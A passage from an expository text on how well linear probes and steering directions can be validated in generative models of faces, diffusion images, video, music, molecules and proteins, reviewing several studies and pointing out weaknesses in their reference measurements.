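When a researcher selects a direction for its effect on some examples, its success on those examples is weaker evidence that it works, so it has to succeed again on new ones. In two of the upper layers of Gemma, Sadeghi and Becker's best direction for truthfulness on one set of questions pushed the answers the wrong way on another. New examples will not reveal that a direction works through a normally inactive pathway, because such a direction can work on every input. To detect this, the researcher also has to exchange the whole component that contains the direction, as Makelov and colleagues did, and see whether the effect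 remains.

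## How well do the checks work on images, video and music?

For images, video and music, the reference measurement can range from objective, such as a program that detects which note is sounding, to subjective, such as a listener's opinion about genre. The quality of this measurement limits what a probe or an edit can show, even when the direction is good.

### Face attributes and their entanglement

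InterFaceGAN, which Shen and colleagues published in 2020, is an early method for editing generated faces with linear probes. It works as follows:

1. Generate many faces, and let an attribute classifier (a separate network that recognises features such as glasses) score each picture.
2. Fit a linear boundary between the latent states of faces with the attribute and those without it.
3. Take the boundary's normal, the vector of length one at right angles to it, as the direction.
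4. Add multiples of this direction to new latent states and look at the resulting faces.

The normal is the probe's list of weights scaled to length one, so InterFaceGAN uses one vector for both reading and steering.

Its best-known problem is entanglement, which means that an edit for one attribute also changes another. Steering a face towards old age tends to add glasses, for example. Older people wear glasses more often in the photographs that such generators learn from, so the two directions overlap. Shen and colleagues dealt with this by removing the direction of one attribute from that of the other:

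v′ = v_age − (v_age · v_glasses) v_glasses

Suppose the direction for age is (0.8, 0.6) and the direction for glasses is (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.6, and subtracting 0.6 × (0, 1) from the age direction leaves (0.8, 0). A step along this new direction raises the score for age and leaves the score for glasses unchanged.

The projection guarantees only that the probe's score for glasses stays the same, so the generator may still draw glasses. A direction can also work for some faces and fail for others. In *PolyGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) present an interface for exploring image generators through simple vector arithmetic. They describe linear steering as an approximation whose validity depends on the model and the starting point.

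With thousands of pictures, researchers usually check for glasses with an attribute classifier, which makes mistakes. If it correctly labels 95% of faces with glasses and 95% of faces without them, a true rise from 10% to 50% of faces with glasses will look like a rise from 14% to 50%. Random errors like these mostly make an edit look weaker than it is.

Classifier errors that follow the entanglement are more harmful. Suppose the classifier wrongly reports glasses on a quarter of older faces. An edit that ages every face and adds no glasses would seem to add glasses to a quarter of them. If the same classifier also labelled the examples used to train the probe, the probe's direction may contain the same mistake, and the measurement won't reveal it. A second classifier or a sample of human labels gives some protection.

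### What changes over many denoising steps?

A diffusion model updates its latent state at every denoising step, so a researcher has to choose a step as well as a layer. A direction found at one step may not work at another, and later steps may amplify or undo an edit. A probe at an early step predicts a property of the final image, which doesn't exist yet.

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg's *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), an early study of this kind, showed that linear probes can decode a scene's depth and the structure of its main object at early denoising steps (as recounted in Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu's *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, 2026). When Chen and colleagues edited these representations, the layout of the generated scene changed, which is evidence that the model uses them. A generated scene has no true depth, so the reference measurement has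 to be another network's estimate.

Information about a picture comes partly from the prompt and partly from the denoising process. In *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) looked for information that comes from the prompt. They gave Stable Diffusion 1,000 single nouns, such as "bear", and trained linear probes (ridge regressions) to predict people's ratings of each noun on 229 attributes, such as whether it is dangerous. They fitted separate probes to CLIP, the text encoder that turns the prompt into vectors, and to the denoising network at each of 50 steps.

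The probes on CLIP's final layer had the smallest error. The error stayed nearly constant at the denoising network's narrow layer, while at the network's output it rose over the early steps and then levelled off. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that CLIP supplies the meaning and the diffusion process only turns it into a picture.

The study's labels made this result likely from the start. People rated the word "bear" rather than the bears in the generated images, and the word's encoding is the same for every image. So the study shows where the model holds general knowledge about bears, but it can't show where the model sets the colour or pose of a particular bear.

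Braunstein and colleagues also report that attributes become more entangled during denoising. They compared the weights of different probes and measured the share of attribute pairs that are unrelated in human ratings but related in the weights. This share was 3.7% in CLIP, 10.1% at the narrow layer and 20.2% at the output.

Part of this increase may come from the statistical test. Two random lists of n weights typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, so longer lists can count as related at a lower similarity. The CLIP probes had about 120 weights each, which gives a typical chance cosine of about 0.09. The probes had at least 600 weights at the narrow layer and at least 1,550 at the output, which lowers the chance cosine to at most 0.04 and 0.025 respectively. A cosine of 0.06 would therefore be significant at the output but not in CLIP.

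Yamamoto and colleagues separated the two sources of information directly. They used a language model with 8 billion parameters, rather than a linear probe, to read the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and answer questions about the final image. They trained one such model for each of three points in the 28-step process, using about 2.5 million questions and answers in total.

Some test questions were about details in the prompt, and others were about details the model had added itself, such as the colour of a letter when the prompt specified only a capital A. Accuracy on prompted details stayed about the same from step 6 to step 21, while accuracy on unprompted details tended to rise. Accuracy on layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6, which suggests the model settles them early. It improved much more for colours, textures and clothing.

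Readers that received no activations, or activations from the wrong image, did poorly, so the answers came from the activations. At step 6 the reader clearly outperformed a vision-language model that was given a picture decoded from the same step, but the reader had an advantage because it had been trained on such activations. A wrong answer at an early step could mean either that the detail is still undecided or that the reader failed to extract it.

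To test whether the model uses the information the reader found, Yamamoto and colleagues ranked 1,375 components of the generator by their estimated effect on an attribute, such as whether a picture is an oil painting or a watercolour. They replaced the outputs of the top components with those from a run that produced the other version. Replacing the outputs of the top four changed the attribute in 56.2% of images, compared with 7.5% for four random components. With 32 components, the figures were 86.3% and 12.5%.

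They also used the reader to train small additions to the generator's weights that push pictures towards a style or type of lighting. This differs from steering by adding a direction, but like Sadeghi and Becker, they compared methods under a fixed limit, in this case on how much the pictures could change. At the strictest limit, the target attribute appeared in 40.6% of images, compared with 16.8% for Concept Sliders, an existing method that learns from pairs of prompts. At the loosest limit, the gap was much smaller (81.2% against 75.8%). A language model judged all these images, and Yamamoto and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.

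### Choices that the prompt leaves open

The prompt "a photo of a person" doesn't specify gender, age or hair colour, so the generator has to fill in these details. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*. They generated images from generic prompts, labelled each finished image with an automatic classifier, and fitted a logistic regression at every layer and step to predict the label.

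Probes after self-attention layers were generally more accurate at predicting gender than probes after cross-attention layers. In cross-attention layers, the image takes in information from the prompt, while in self-attention layers, parts of the image exchange information with each other. The result fits the idea that the choice of gender starts in the random noise and that self-attention makes parts of the picture, such as the hairstyle and make-up, agree with each other.

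Zaleska and colleagues then steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the probes' weights. For each batch of images they picked a target group at random, so that successful steering would produce an even mix. They measured the distance between the actual mix and the desired one. For two groups with shares p and 1 − p and an even target, this is

distance = √[(p − 0.5)² + (0.5 − p)²] = √2 · |p − 0.5|

| | Gender | Age | Race |
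|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |

For gender, these distances correspond to splits of about 90 to 10, 76 to 24 and 56 to 44. The steering did little measurable harm to the images. The match between image and prompt fell from 0.6155 to 0.6136 for gender, and a standard measure of how much the images differ from real photographs of faces improved from 120.1 to 118.3.

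FairFace, the classifier that measured the final mix, did not label the examples for the probes, which reduces the risk of shared errors. The paper's comparison with existing methods is mixed, although the abstract claims better results. For gender and age, the existing method DiffLens scored 0.046 and 0.049, while the new method's best scores were 0.087 and 0.133 (lower is better). For race, the new method scored 0.266 and DiffLens 0.401, but a third method scored 0.175.

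The choice of layers also mattered in a larger model, SDXL. With the prompt "a photo of the USA president", the researchers steered 100 images towards Barack Obama. Steering the 20 layers with the best probes succeeded 83% of the time, and the similarity to the original images was 0.893. Steering all 70 layers succeeded 91% of the time but lowered the similarity to 0.779. Steering 20 random layers succeeded 51% of the time, with a similarity of 0.932. The prompt sometimes produces Obama without steering, so steering contributes less than these percentages suggest, and the comparison has no unsteered baseline to show how much less.

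A researcher who wants labelled examples could skip the classifier and prompt for "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman". Zaleska and colleagues tested whether such prompts give the same latent states as when the model chooses a man or a woman by itself. They fitted a probe to tell the two kinds of state apart in images of men. If the states were alike, the probe would be right half the time.

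| Explicit prompt | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|
| A younger person | 88.9% |
| A dark hair person | 88.6% |
| A light hair person | 80.4% |
| A happy person | 79.3% |
| A woman | 70.5% |
| An older person | 68.6% |
| A man | 62.1% |
| A sad person | 56.8% |

Zaleska and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms to make spontaneous choices and to follow instructions. The accuracies don't establish this, because the two groups of images also had different prompts, and the probe may only be detecting traces of the extra words. The accuracies do show a distribution shift, so a probe fitted on explicit prompts may misjudge images from generic ones. Researchers should test it on generic prompts before relying on it.

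The shift made little difference to steering. The direction from generic prompts brought the gender distance to 0.089, and the direction from explicit prompts brought it to 0.087. The generic direction changed the images somewhat less, with a similarity to the originals of 0.883 against 0.850. The four figures in the paper's main result for gender are identical to those for the explicit direction, although the method it describes uses generic prompts. The comparison covers only gender, where the two kinds of state were harder to tell apart than for hair colour or youth.

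### Predicting quality before the picture exists

If early states indicate how a picture will turn out, a service could stop bad runs and save most of their computation. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a predictor for this purpose in *Diffusion Probe*. It uses cross-attention maps, which show the parts of the image that each word of the prompt affects. In their examples, a word's map is compact when the object comes out well and diffuse when it doesn't. For a prompt that mentioned building blocks, the map for those words was scattered at step 5, and the blocks were missing from the final image.

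This probe is a convolutional network, which applies small learned filters across the maps in several layers, so its success doesn't show that a linear probe could predict image quality from the latent state. Cui and colleagues report a correlation above 0.7 with the final quality score and an AUROC above 0.9 across several generators, including SDXL and FLUX.1. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of the variation in the scores.

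The quality score comes from a reward model, a network trained to rate images, so the probe predicts that network's rating and can at best match it. This may be good enough for choosing which of ten runs to finish, and the user can still look at the result. It is weaker evidence that a particular image is good or matches its prompt. Cui and colleagues also use the probe's predictions as a reward when training generators. Errors matter more there, because the training favours any image that the probe overrates.

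### Video and physical plausibility

Some errors in a video can't be detected from any single frame. For example, a ball can pass through a wall while every frame looks normal. A simulator can supply labelled examples for a probe, such as pairs of clips in which a ball either bounces off a wall or goes through it. The two clips in each pair have to match in length, objects and amount of motion, or the probe could distinguish them by one of those differences.

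Generated clips are harder to label because no simulator recorded where the objects were. People have to judge the clip, or a tracking program has to reconstruct the motion, and the program may fail on exactly the clips where objects merge or vanish. Wang and Gao probed a video model for object positions, but that model answers questions about videos and doesn't generate them, so their results don't show whether probes can check generated video. Rayworld's rules give exact predictions, but its rows of brightness values are far simpler than a video.

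### Reading and steering music

Music theory has clearly defined concepts. *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?* (Wei, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynTheory, a collection of synthetic clips that each isolate one concept, such as a note, a chord type or a tempo. The note clips cover all 12 pitch classes (C, C sharp, D and so on, regardless of octave), each played by 92 instruments, so a probe cannot use the instrument to guess the note.

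Wei and colleagues fitted probes to the music generators Jukebox and MusicGen. They measured R² for tempo and accuracy for six other concepts. Averaged over all seven, the best layers scored 0.984 for Jukebox and between 0.914 and 0.950 for three sizes of MusicGen. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, so these scores don't show that the concepts are linearly decodable.

The baseline, standard audio features computed from the sound without any generator, averaged 0.936. For single notes, a feature that measures the energy in each pitch class scored 0.954, compared with 0.866 for the largest MusicGen. The probes therefore show that the generators keep information about music theory, but not that they represent it better than simple signal processing does. The study includes no edits, so it doesn't show whether the generators use this information.

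Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, took that step with the largest MusicGen. A recursive feature machine finds a direction by repeating three steps:

1. Fit a nonlinear predictor f of the property to the latent states.
2. At each example, compute the gradient g, which is the direction in which f rises fastest. Then average the products ggᵀ over the n examples: M = (1/n) Σ ggᵀ.
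3. Rescale the latent states to stretch the directions to which f is most sensitive, and fit again.

The main axis of M becomes the steering direction. The products keep opposite gradients from cancelling out. For example, (2, 0) and (−2, 0) average to zero, but each adds 4 to the first entry of the sum. The gradients come from the predictor, not MusicGen, so whether the direction changes the music can only be checked in the audio.

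The edits are ordinary steering, with the direction added at many layers. Zhao and colleagues measured some effects on the audio without a probe. For notes, they checked whether the target pitch class had the most energy. For chords, they used a chord-recognition program, and for tempo, they counted how many sounds began each second.

| Property | Linear probe | Feature machine | Audio, weakest to strongest steering | Audio, prompt only |
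|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 76.1% | 85.0% | 18.5% to 66.5% correct | 36.0% correct |
| Chord type | 83.4% | 98.4% | 24.4% to 35.0% correct | 26.4% correct |
| Tempo | R² 0.972 | R² 0.985 | 26.2 to 18.7 per second (slower), 30.5 to 31.7 (faster) | 25.0 (slow), 30.6 (fast) |

The abstract reports a larger effect for notes, a rise from 0.23 to 0.82. That figure comes from a feature-machine probe, which is different from the probe that supplied the direction, but both came from the same synthetic data. The 0.23 is the result with the weakest steering, not without steering. The direct measurement of the audio is better evidence, and it still shows a large effect. Weak steering did worse than naming the note in the prompt, while strong steering combined with the prompt reached 85.1%.

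Probe accuracy predicted steering success poorly. Of the six concepts, the feature machines classified notes least accurately, yet notes were the easiest to steer. For scales, the feature machine reached 95.6% accuracy, but strong steering produced the intended scale in only 17.6% of clips according to the probe, compared with 14.3% for guessing. A plain linear probe reached only 15.8% on scales, so a nonlinear classifier can easily detect a concept that a linear probe misses almost entirely.

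Steering reduced quality more for some properties than for others. CLAP, a score for how well the audio matches the text prompt, is 0.332 for unsteered MusicGen. It fell to 0.303 at the strongest setting for notes, a drop of 0.029 compared with the "approximately 0.02" in the abstract, and to 0.264 for time signatures. Steering towards two concepts at once lowered the score much further, to as little as 0.133. In a listening test with 12 people, average ratings for notes rose from 57.1 without steering to 72.9 with it. The listeners gave one rating for sound quality and the intended property together, so a gain in one could hide a loss in the other.

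### A melody in a diffusion model

Steering towards a melody requires a different target at each moment, whereas a single note needs only one constant push. In *Pitch-Class Steering for Diffusion-Based Music Generation via Latent-Space Probes*, Ye, Zheng and Zang (2026) tried to steer Stable Audio Open, a diffusion model for music, towards melodies. Their probe is a small convolutional network, so it is not linear either. It detects which pitch classes are sounding in each short slice of the latent state, with an F1 of 0.663 on new piano recordings. F1 fell to 0.579 with heavy noise added to the state, as in the middle of denoising.

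From 40% of the way through the denoising process, they applied a form of gradient steering at every second step, moving the latent state to reduce the probe's error:

z ← z − clamp(λ · [rms(z) / rms(g)] · g, ±0.05 · rms(z))

Here z is the latent state, g is the gradient of the error, rms is the typical size of the entries, and λ sets the strength. The clamp stops any entry from moving more than 5% of the typical size in one step. Looser limits caused audible artefacts.

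The reference measurement was the share of moments with the right pitch class, as determined by a pitch-tracking program. Across 27 trials, the share rose from 0.112 without guidance to 0.274 at λ = 0.05. Raising λ to 0.20 made no further difference, probably because the clamp already cut most of the changes to the same size.

The 27% match may understate how well the clips followed the melody, because the tracker follows only one voice and in piano music may pick up the accompaniment. To estimate the level of chance, Ye and colleagues scored each clip against its target moved up by one to eleven semitones. The guided clips then matched in only 6.6% of moments at λ = 0.05. The unguided clips matched the true target slightly more often than the moved ones (11.2% against 8.1%), but the difference was not significant. This comparison is stronger evidence than the improvement over unguided clips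 alone, because it shows that the guidance moved the music towards the requested notes in particular. The study used three melodies, all from one scale, and one random seed.

### Genre, and other properties without a clear answer

No tool measures genre as directly as a pitch tracker measures pitch. In *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering*, Joe, Harshith and colleagues (2025) steered the smallest MusicGen model with the weights of linear probes for rock, classical, electronic and jazz. They used CLAP to score how well a clip fit the name of the target genre, and asked 24 listeners to choose between a steered clip and one made from a text prompt.

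| Change of genre | CLAP change, steered | CLAP change, prompted | Musicians preferring steered | Other listeners preferring steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock to classical | +0.108 | +0.096 | 80.5% | 72.6% |
| Classical to electronic | +0.206 | +0.128 | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Electronic to jazz | −0.036 | −0.088 | 78.5% | 69.6% |
| Jazz to rock | +0.152 | +0.047 | 80.5% | 70.0% |

Steering clips from electronic to jazz lowered their CLAP scores for the label "jazz", yet most listeners preferred the steered clips to the other method's. CLAP scores may be a poor measure of jazz, or both methods may have failed and listeners picked the less poor result. The test can't distinguish these explanations because listeners had no unsteered clip for comparison.

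The question also favoured steering. Listeners were asked to pick the better blend of two genres, but the text prompts, such as "Smooth jazz with a saxophone solo and calm piano", described only the target genre. The steered clips started from audio in the first genre, so they were more likely to contain both. Listeners' preference for the steered blends is weak evidence that the probe's direction represents genre. The direction could equally represent instruments or rhythm, and Joe and colleagues accept that the same is true of CLAP's own scores.

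### How objective is the measurement?

The properties in these studies differ in whether a correct answer exists at all, and in how well a program can find it.

| Property | Is there a correct answer? | Measurement on the output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note or melody | Yes | Pitch energy or pitch tracker | Follows the wrong voice |
| Chord type | Mostly | Chord-recognition program | Misreads dense or ambiguous chords |
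| Glasses on a face | Yes, for nearly every picture | A person or a classifier | Confuses glasses with features that accompany them |
| Age or gender of a face | Only as an impression, since the person doesn't exist | Classifier | Repeats the stereotypes in its training data |
| Physical plausibility of a video | Yes, if the objects can be followed | People or a tracking program | Loses objects that merge or vanish |
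| Genre | Partly, by convention | Listeners or CLAP | Responds to instruments or tempo |
| Image quality | No single one | Reward model or people | Reflects the taste of whoever supplied the ratings |

The evidence for notes is the strongest among these studies, because a program can measure them in the audio independently of the probe. Chords can also be measured independently, but those measurements mainly show that chord steering had a small effect. For genre and image quality, a large effect is hard to interpret, because a biased measure can produce one as easily as a successful edit can.

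A measurement that is reliable on ordinary outputs may also fail on edited ones, because strong steering produces faces and sounds unlike those used to test the classifier or pitch tracker. To guard against this, a researcher can have people label a random sample of the edited outputs without knowing which edit each one received, then compare their labels with the program's at every steering strength.

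## How well do they work on molecules and proteins?

A program can count the atoms or rings in a generated molecule, so the reference measurements for those properties are exact. Other properties, such as whether a protein dissolves in water, require laboratory tests. Researchers usually use another trained model's score instead of those tests, but the score can rise while the protein gets worse.

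### A complete check on a molecule generator

Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) carried out a complete check in *Molecules Meet Language*. They trained a variational autoencoder on 794,403 molecules written in SELFIES, a notation that represents a molecule as a string of tokens for atoms, branches and rings. The encoder turns each string into 256 numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the string from them token by token. The autoencoder reproduced 97.8% of unseen strings exactly.

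The researchers trained the model without any information about chemical properties, then froze it. They used RDKit, a chemistry program, to compute 15 properties of each molecule from its structure, and fitted a linear probe for each property.

The string offers the probe some shortcuts. Larger molecules have longer strings, and the rank correlation between string length and the number of heavy (non-hydrogen) atoms is 0.976. A probe could therefore seem to read chemistry when it only reads length. The researchers measured four such confounds: the number of tokens, the number of branch tokens, the number of ring tokens, and token entropy, which is higher when a string uses many different tokens evenly. To control for them, they used residuals:

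1. Fit a regression that predicts the property from the four confounds alone.
2. Subtract its prediction from the true value. The remainder is the residual.
3. Fit a new linear probe that predicts the residual from the latent state, and compute its R² on unseen molecules.

Suppose a molecule has five atoms that can accept a hydrogen bond, and the regression predicts three from the form of its string, so the residual is +2. A probe that reads only the string's length can't predict this residual, because the regression has already used the length.

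The table shows the results for 12 of the properties. The last column describes what happened when the researchers steered along the linear probe's direction.

| Property | Raw R² | Residual R² | Raw R², neural-network probe | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy atoms | 0.975 | 0.655 | 0.996 | Steady rise |
| Structural complexity (BertzCT) | 0.951 | 0.701 | 0.986 | Steady rise |
| Share of carbons with only single bonds (FractionCSP3) | 0.895 | 0.831 | 0.982 | Steady rise |
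| Polar surface area (TPSA) | 0.806 | 0.686 | 0.946 | Steady rise |
| Hydrogen-bond acceptors | 0.801 | 0.676 | 0.926 | Steady rise |
| Preference for oil over water (cLogP) | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.934 | Steady rise |
| Rings | 0.938 | 0.794 | 0.985 | Irregular |
| Difficulty of synthesis (SA score) | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.814 | Unstable |
| Hydrogen-bond donors | 0.500 | 0.462 | 0.792 | Not reported |
| Drug-likeness (QED) | 0.462 | 0.391 | 0.803 | Not reported |
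| Bridgehead atoms | 0.152 | 0.121 | 0.785 | Not reported |
| Spiro atoms | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.628 | Not reported |

The residual R² is the share of the variation left unexplained by the confounds that the probe can predict. For cLogP, the confounds explain 36% of the total variation. The probe predicts 69% of the remaining 64%, which is 44% of the total. Together these make 80%, almost exactly the raw R². So the form of the string could explain a little under half of the raw score, but not the rest.

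For the heavy-atom count, the subtraction removes too much. The length of the string is nearly a count of the atoms, so subtracting what length predicts removes most of the property itself. The fall from 0.975 to 0.655 therefore doesn't mean that the model represents size poorly. In other cases the subtraction may remove too little, because the regression is linear and covers only four confounds. Any nonlinear effect of length would stay in the residual, as would the effect of any other confound.

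Elabid and colleagues also ran some of the usual baselines. With shuffled labels, R² fell to about zero. Refitting the probes on 100 resampled datasets gave nearly the same directions each time. But the raw-property directions were much closer to the confound directions than random directions were, and the residual directions were still somewhat closer than chance.

### From the probe to a decoded molecule

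To test the directions, the researchers encoded 50 molecules and moved each latent state along the probe's direction in 100 steps, from −150 to +150 units. They decoded every point and used RDKit to compute the property of the resulting molecule as the reference measurement. For six properties, the median over the 50 molecules rose steadily. The number of rings rose less regularly, and molecules decoded far from the starting point were harder to synthesise.

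The six successes are good evidence that the decoder responds to these directions, but they don't show that each direction controls only its own property. The researchers steered with the directions for the raw properties, not the residuals, so steering may partly make the string longer. Larger molecules tend to have more hydrogen-bond acceptors and more polar surface. The result for FractionCSP3 is the most convincing, since steering moved the property across nearly its full range and a share can't rise just because the molecule grows.

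Steering along the confound directions and along random ones would show how much of the other effects comes from growth, but the paper reports that comparison only for a weaker version of the model. Some property directions also overlap. Those for polar surface area and hydrogen-bond acceptors have a cosine similarity of 0.82, so editing one property largely edits the other.

The edits also move states very far, by up to 150 units. In 256 dimensions, a random vector from the bell-shaped distribution that the training aims for would lie about 16 units from the centre. The training enforced that distribution only weakly, so real states may lie further out, but the paper doesn't report how far. Every decoded molecule is valid, but this gives little reassurance because SELFIES guarantees a valid molecule for any string.

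Another version of the model, with a simpler decoder that writes all the tokens at once, shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful steering. It reproduced 99.8% of strings exactly, and a linear probe on it reached an R² of 0.782 for FractionCSP3. But when the researchers steered it along the probe's direction, the decoded molecule often stayed the same over a wide range and then changed abruptly, which made the direction nearly useless for editing.

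The choice of regression may also matter. Elabid and colleagues steered with unpenalised weights, arguing that a penalty could turn the direction away from the best fit. Emneby and colleagues found that, in language models, a penalty brought the probe's direction closer to one the model uses. The molecule study has no decoded results for penalised probes or the mean difference, so it doesn't show whether either would steer better than unpenalised weights.

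### Properties without a single direction

Linear probes could hardly predict how many bridgehead or spiro atoms a molecule has, but small neural networks could. Bridgehead atoms sit where the bridges of a ring system meet, and a spiro atom joins two rings that share no other atom. The neural networks also predicted hydrogen-bond donors, drug-likeness and the number of rotatable bonds better than linear probes did, but by a smaller margin.

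A latent state can encode a property even if no single direction increases that property at every state. Suppose the property equals the product of two entries. It rises fastest along (1, 1) at the state (1, 1), and along (−1, −1) at the state (−1, −1). These directions are opposite, so no single small push raises the property at both states. The alternative is to compute a direction at each state, as in the gradient steering of Rayworld. The researcher moves the latent state a small step along the gradient of the neural-network probe and recomputes the gradient after every step, so the path can curve. Elabid and colleagues describe this method but report no molecules decoded with it. The neural network's high R² doesn't show that such steps would change the molecule as intended.

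### When the predicted number moves and the molecule doesn't

In *Latent Molecular Rollout Towards Causal World Models*, Wang (2026) measured both the prediction of pKa and the decoded molecule, and got very different results for the two. pKa is a measure of acidity that is lower for stronger acids. The model combines an 8-billion-parameter language model with a separate molecule encoder, and Wang trained it on 9,202 measured values.

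An early version of the predictor took a shortcut, because the question contained the molecule's structure as text in addition to the encoder's features. Wang tested this on 24 molecules by swapping each input for that of another molecule. Swapping the text raised the average error from 1.17 to 4.08 pKa units, and the predictions fitted the other molecule instead. Swapping the features left the error at 1.17. Since the model relied on the text, not the features, Wang removed the text. The final predictor had an average error of 2.087 on 1,151 test molecules.

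Wang then moved 30 latent states towards a target pKa two units from the starting prediction. After 20 steps, the median distance from the target fell from 2.000 to 0.251. But Wang measured this distance with the same predictor that guided the steps, as in Wang and Gao's experiment with object positions, so the result is little evidence about the pKa of any actual molecule.

The next test decoded the edited states of 80 molecules. Wang adjusted six of the model's input vectors until its internal state matched the desired one almost perfectly, with a median cosine of 0.99997. When the generator always chose the likeliest token, it wrote the same output as before in 79 of the 80 cases. The one new molecule had moved the wrong way, according to the predictor. With random sampling from a fixed seed, all 80 outputs stayed the same. (The abstract counts no changes in either test.)

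Adding the direction straight to the final internal state also changed nothing, at any of four strengths. Even the strongest edit moved the state by less than 2% of its length. A larger edit, or one at another point in the model, might still change the molecule.

The predictor was also a poor guide to how far to move. Wang trained a small network to propose an edit for a requested change in pKa. On 43 pairs of molecules, the predictor's estimate of each edit's effect correlated with the requested change at 0.585. But when Wang gave the predictor the actual directions between the paired molecules, its estimates had no clear relation to the measured differences (correlation −0.093). The higher figure may therefore reflect agreement between the two networks rather than actual changes in acidity.

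Wang also fine-tuned a generator to write molecules with a requested pKa. The pKa moved in the right direction for 68.6% of 255 requests. A baseline that gives every output a pKa of 3.74 scored 67.1%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the best of eight candidates raised the score to 80%, but that choice used the learned predictor to compare candidates with the target. No one measured the generated molecules in a laboratory.

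### Steering proteins towards a better score

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and its folded shape largely determines what it does. Protein language models learn from natural sequences, for example by filling in hidden amino acids. *Steering Protein Language Models* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied the mean difference to three of these models, ESM2, ESM3 and ProLLaMA.

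They took 100 proteins with a high predicted melting temperature (above 70°C) and 100 with a low one (below 50°C), all related to the enzyme lysozyme. For solubility, they chose proteins with a predicted probability above 0.8 or below 0.15. At every layer after the input, they added the mean difference v and restored the state's original length:

h′ = (h + αv) · |h| / |h + αv|

To generate proteins with ESM2 and ESM3, the researchers started from a natural protein, hid a tenth of its amino acids, had the steered model fill them in, and moved on to the next tenth. They generated 1,000 proteins for each method and scored them with the same kind of learned predictor.

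| Model and property | No steering | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2, melting temperature | 56.5°C | 63.6°C | 82.2°C |
| ESM3, melting temperature | 55.2°C | 62.8°C | 82.1°C |
| ProLLaMA, melting temperature | 56.2°C | 57.2°C | 67.7°C |
| ESM2, solubility | 0.289 | 0.356 | 0.494 |
| ESM3, solubility | 0.257 | 0.318 | 0.582 |
| ProLLaMA, solubility | 0.230 | 0.241 | 0.276 |

Huang and colleagues also used the direction to decide where to edit a protein. They computed the cosine between each amino acid's latent state and the mean difference, replaced the amino acids with the lowest values, and repeated the process. With ESM3, this raised the predicted melting temperature of one group of proteins from 59.8°C to 88.4°C. On the least soluble proteins, the method scored 0.397, worse than the 0.530 scored by AdaLead, an existing search method.

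These gains are hard to interpret because the same predictors were used to choose the examples that define the direction and to score the resulting proteins. The scores therefore can't reveal the predictors' mistakes, just as they couldn't if one classifier were used both to label faces for a probe and to score the edited pictures. Both predictors also take their features from ESM2, one of the steered models, so an edit might raise the score by changing those features without improving the protein.

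The study didn't check whether the proteins would fold, and we can't infer this from its other measures. Steering ESM2 towards solubility raised novelty, the average difference from known lysozyme-like proteins, from 0.596 to 0.880. Sequences that match no known protein count as completely different, so a meaningless string would score as highly novel.

### What happens to the structure?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*, repeated this kind of steering on ESM2 and added a check on structure using ESMFold, a network that predicts a protein's shape and gives a confidence score for the prediction. On proteins with low solubility, increasing the steering strength from 0 to 1 raised the predicted solubility from 0.12 to 0.38 but lowered the confidence score from 0.66 to 0.32.

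At a steering strength of 0.2, ESMFold's confidence had already fallen to 0.60, while predicted solubility had barely changed. In an extreme case, the steered model generated a chain made only of glycine, the simplest amino acid. Its predicted solubility was 0.99, but ESMFold's confidence was 0.35.

The predictor's score doesn't always rise, either. On proteins not selected for solubility, steering towards higher solubility at a strength of 0.5 lowered the predicted value from 0.514 to 0.404. The researchers had retrained both predictors because the originals weren't public. On lysozyme-like proteins steered at a strength of 1, the average melting temperature from the new predictor was 46.0°C, far below the 82.2°C that Huang and colleagues reported for ESM2 at the same strength, their default. The starting proteins differed too, so the predictors may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the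 researchers didn't reproduce the claimed gain of 26 degrees, which should have persisted with a different predictor.

Zhang and colleagues found a sign of the problem in the latent states. For each of the 1,280 entries at the middle layer, they computed the mean and standard deviation over natural proteins. They then scored each generated protein by

M = average over tokens of Σ [(entry − natural mean) / natural standard deviation]²

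On natural proteins each squared term averages 1, so M should be near 1,280. M averaged 1,226 for unsteered proteins, 642 for strongly steered ones, and 604 for random strings of amino acids. The steered states are unnatural because they lie too close to the average in every entry. Shrinking all the deviations by 30% halves M. Restoring each state's length after the edit doesn't prevent this, because the deviations can shrink while the length stays the same.

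The proposed remedy is a filter that leaves the generator alone and discards finished proteins whose score is too low. To pass, a protein needs

M ≥ 1280 − √(2 × 1280) ≈ 1229

The table gives the averages before and after filtering, for proteins that the researchers had not selected for either property.

| Steering | Share kept | Predicted property | Confidence in structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, scored for solubility | 50% | 0.514 → 0.611 | 0.578 → 0.723 |
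| Solubility, strength 0.5 | 16% | 0.404 → 0.491 | 0.401 → 0.647 |
| Solubility, strength 1 | 0% | 0.450 → none left | 0.326 → none left |
| None, scored for melting temperature | 50% | 52.1°C → 52.1°C | 0.578 → 0.723 |
| Melting temperature, strength 0.5 | 20% | 56.8°C → 63.6°C | 0.446 → 0.633 |
| Melting temperature, strength 2 | 100% | 44.5°C → 44.5°C | 0.470 → 0.470 |

At a strength of 0.5, filtering selected much better proteins from each steered group. For solubility, however, filtering alone worked better than steering and filtering together, giving proteins with higher predicted solubility and higher confidence. For melting temperature, the combination gave values about 11 degrees higher than filtering alone, but with somewhat lower confidence.

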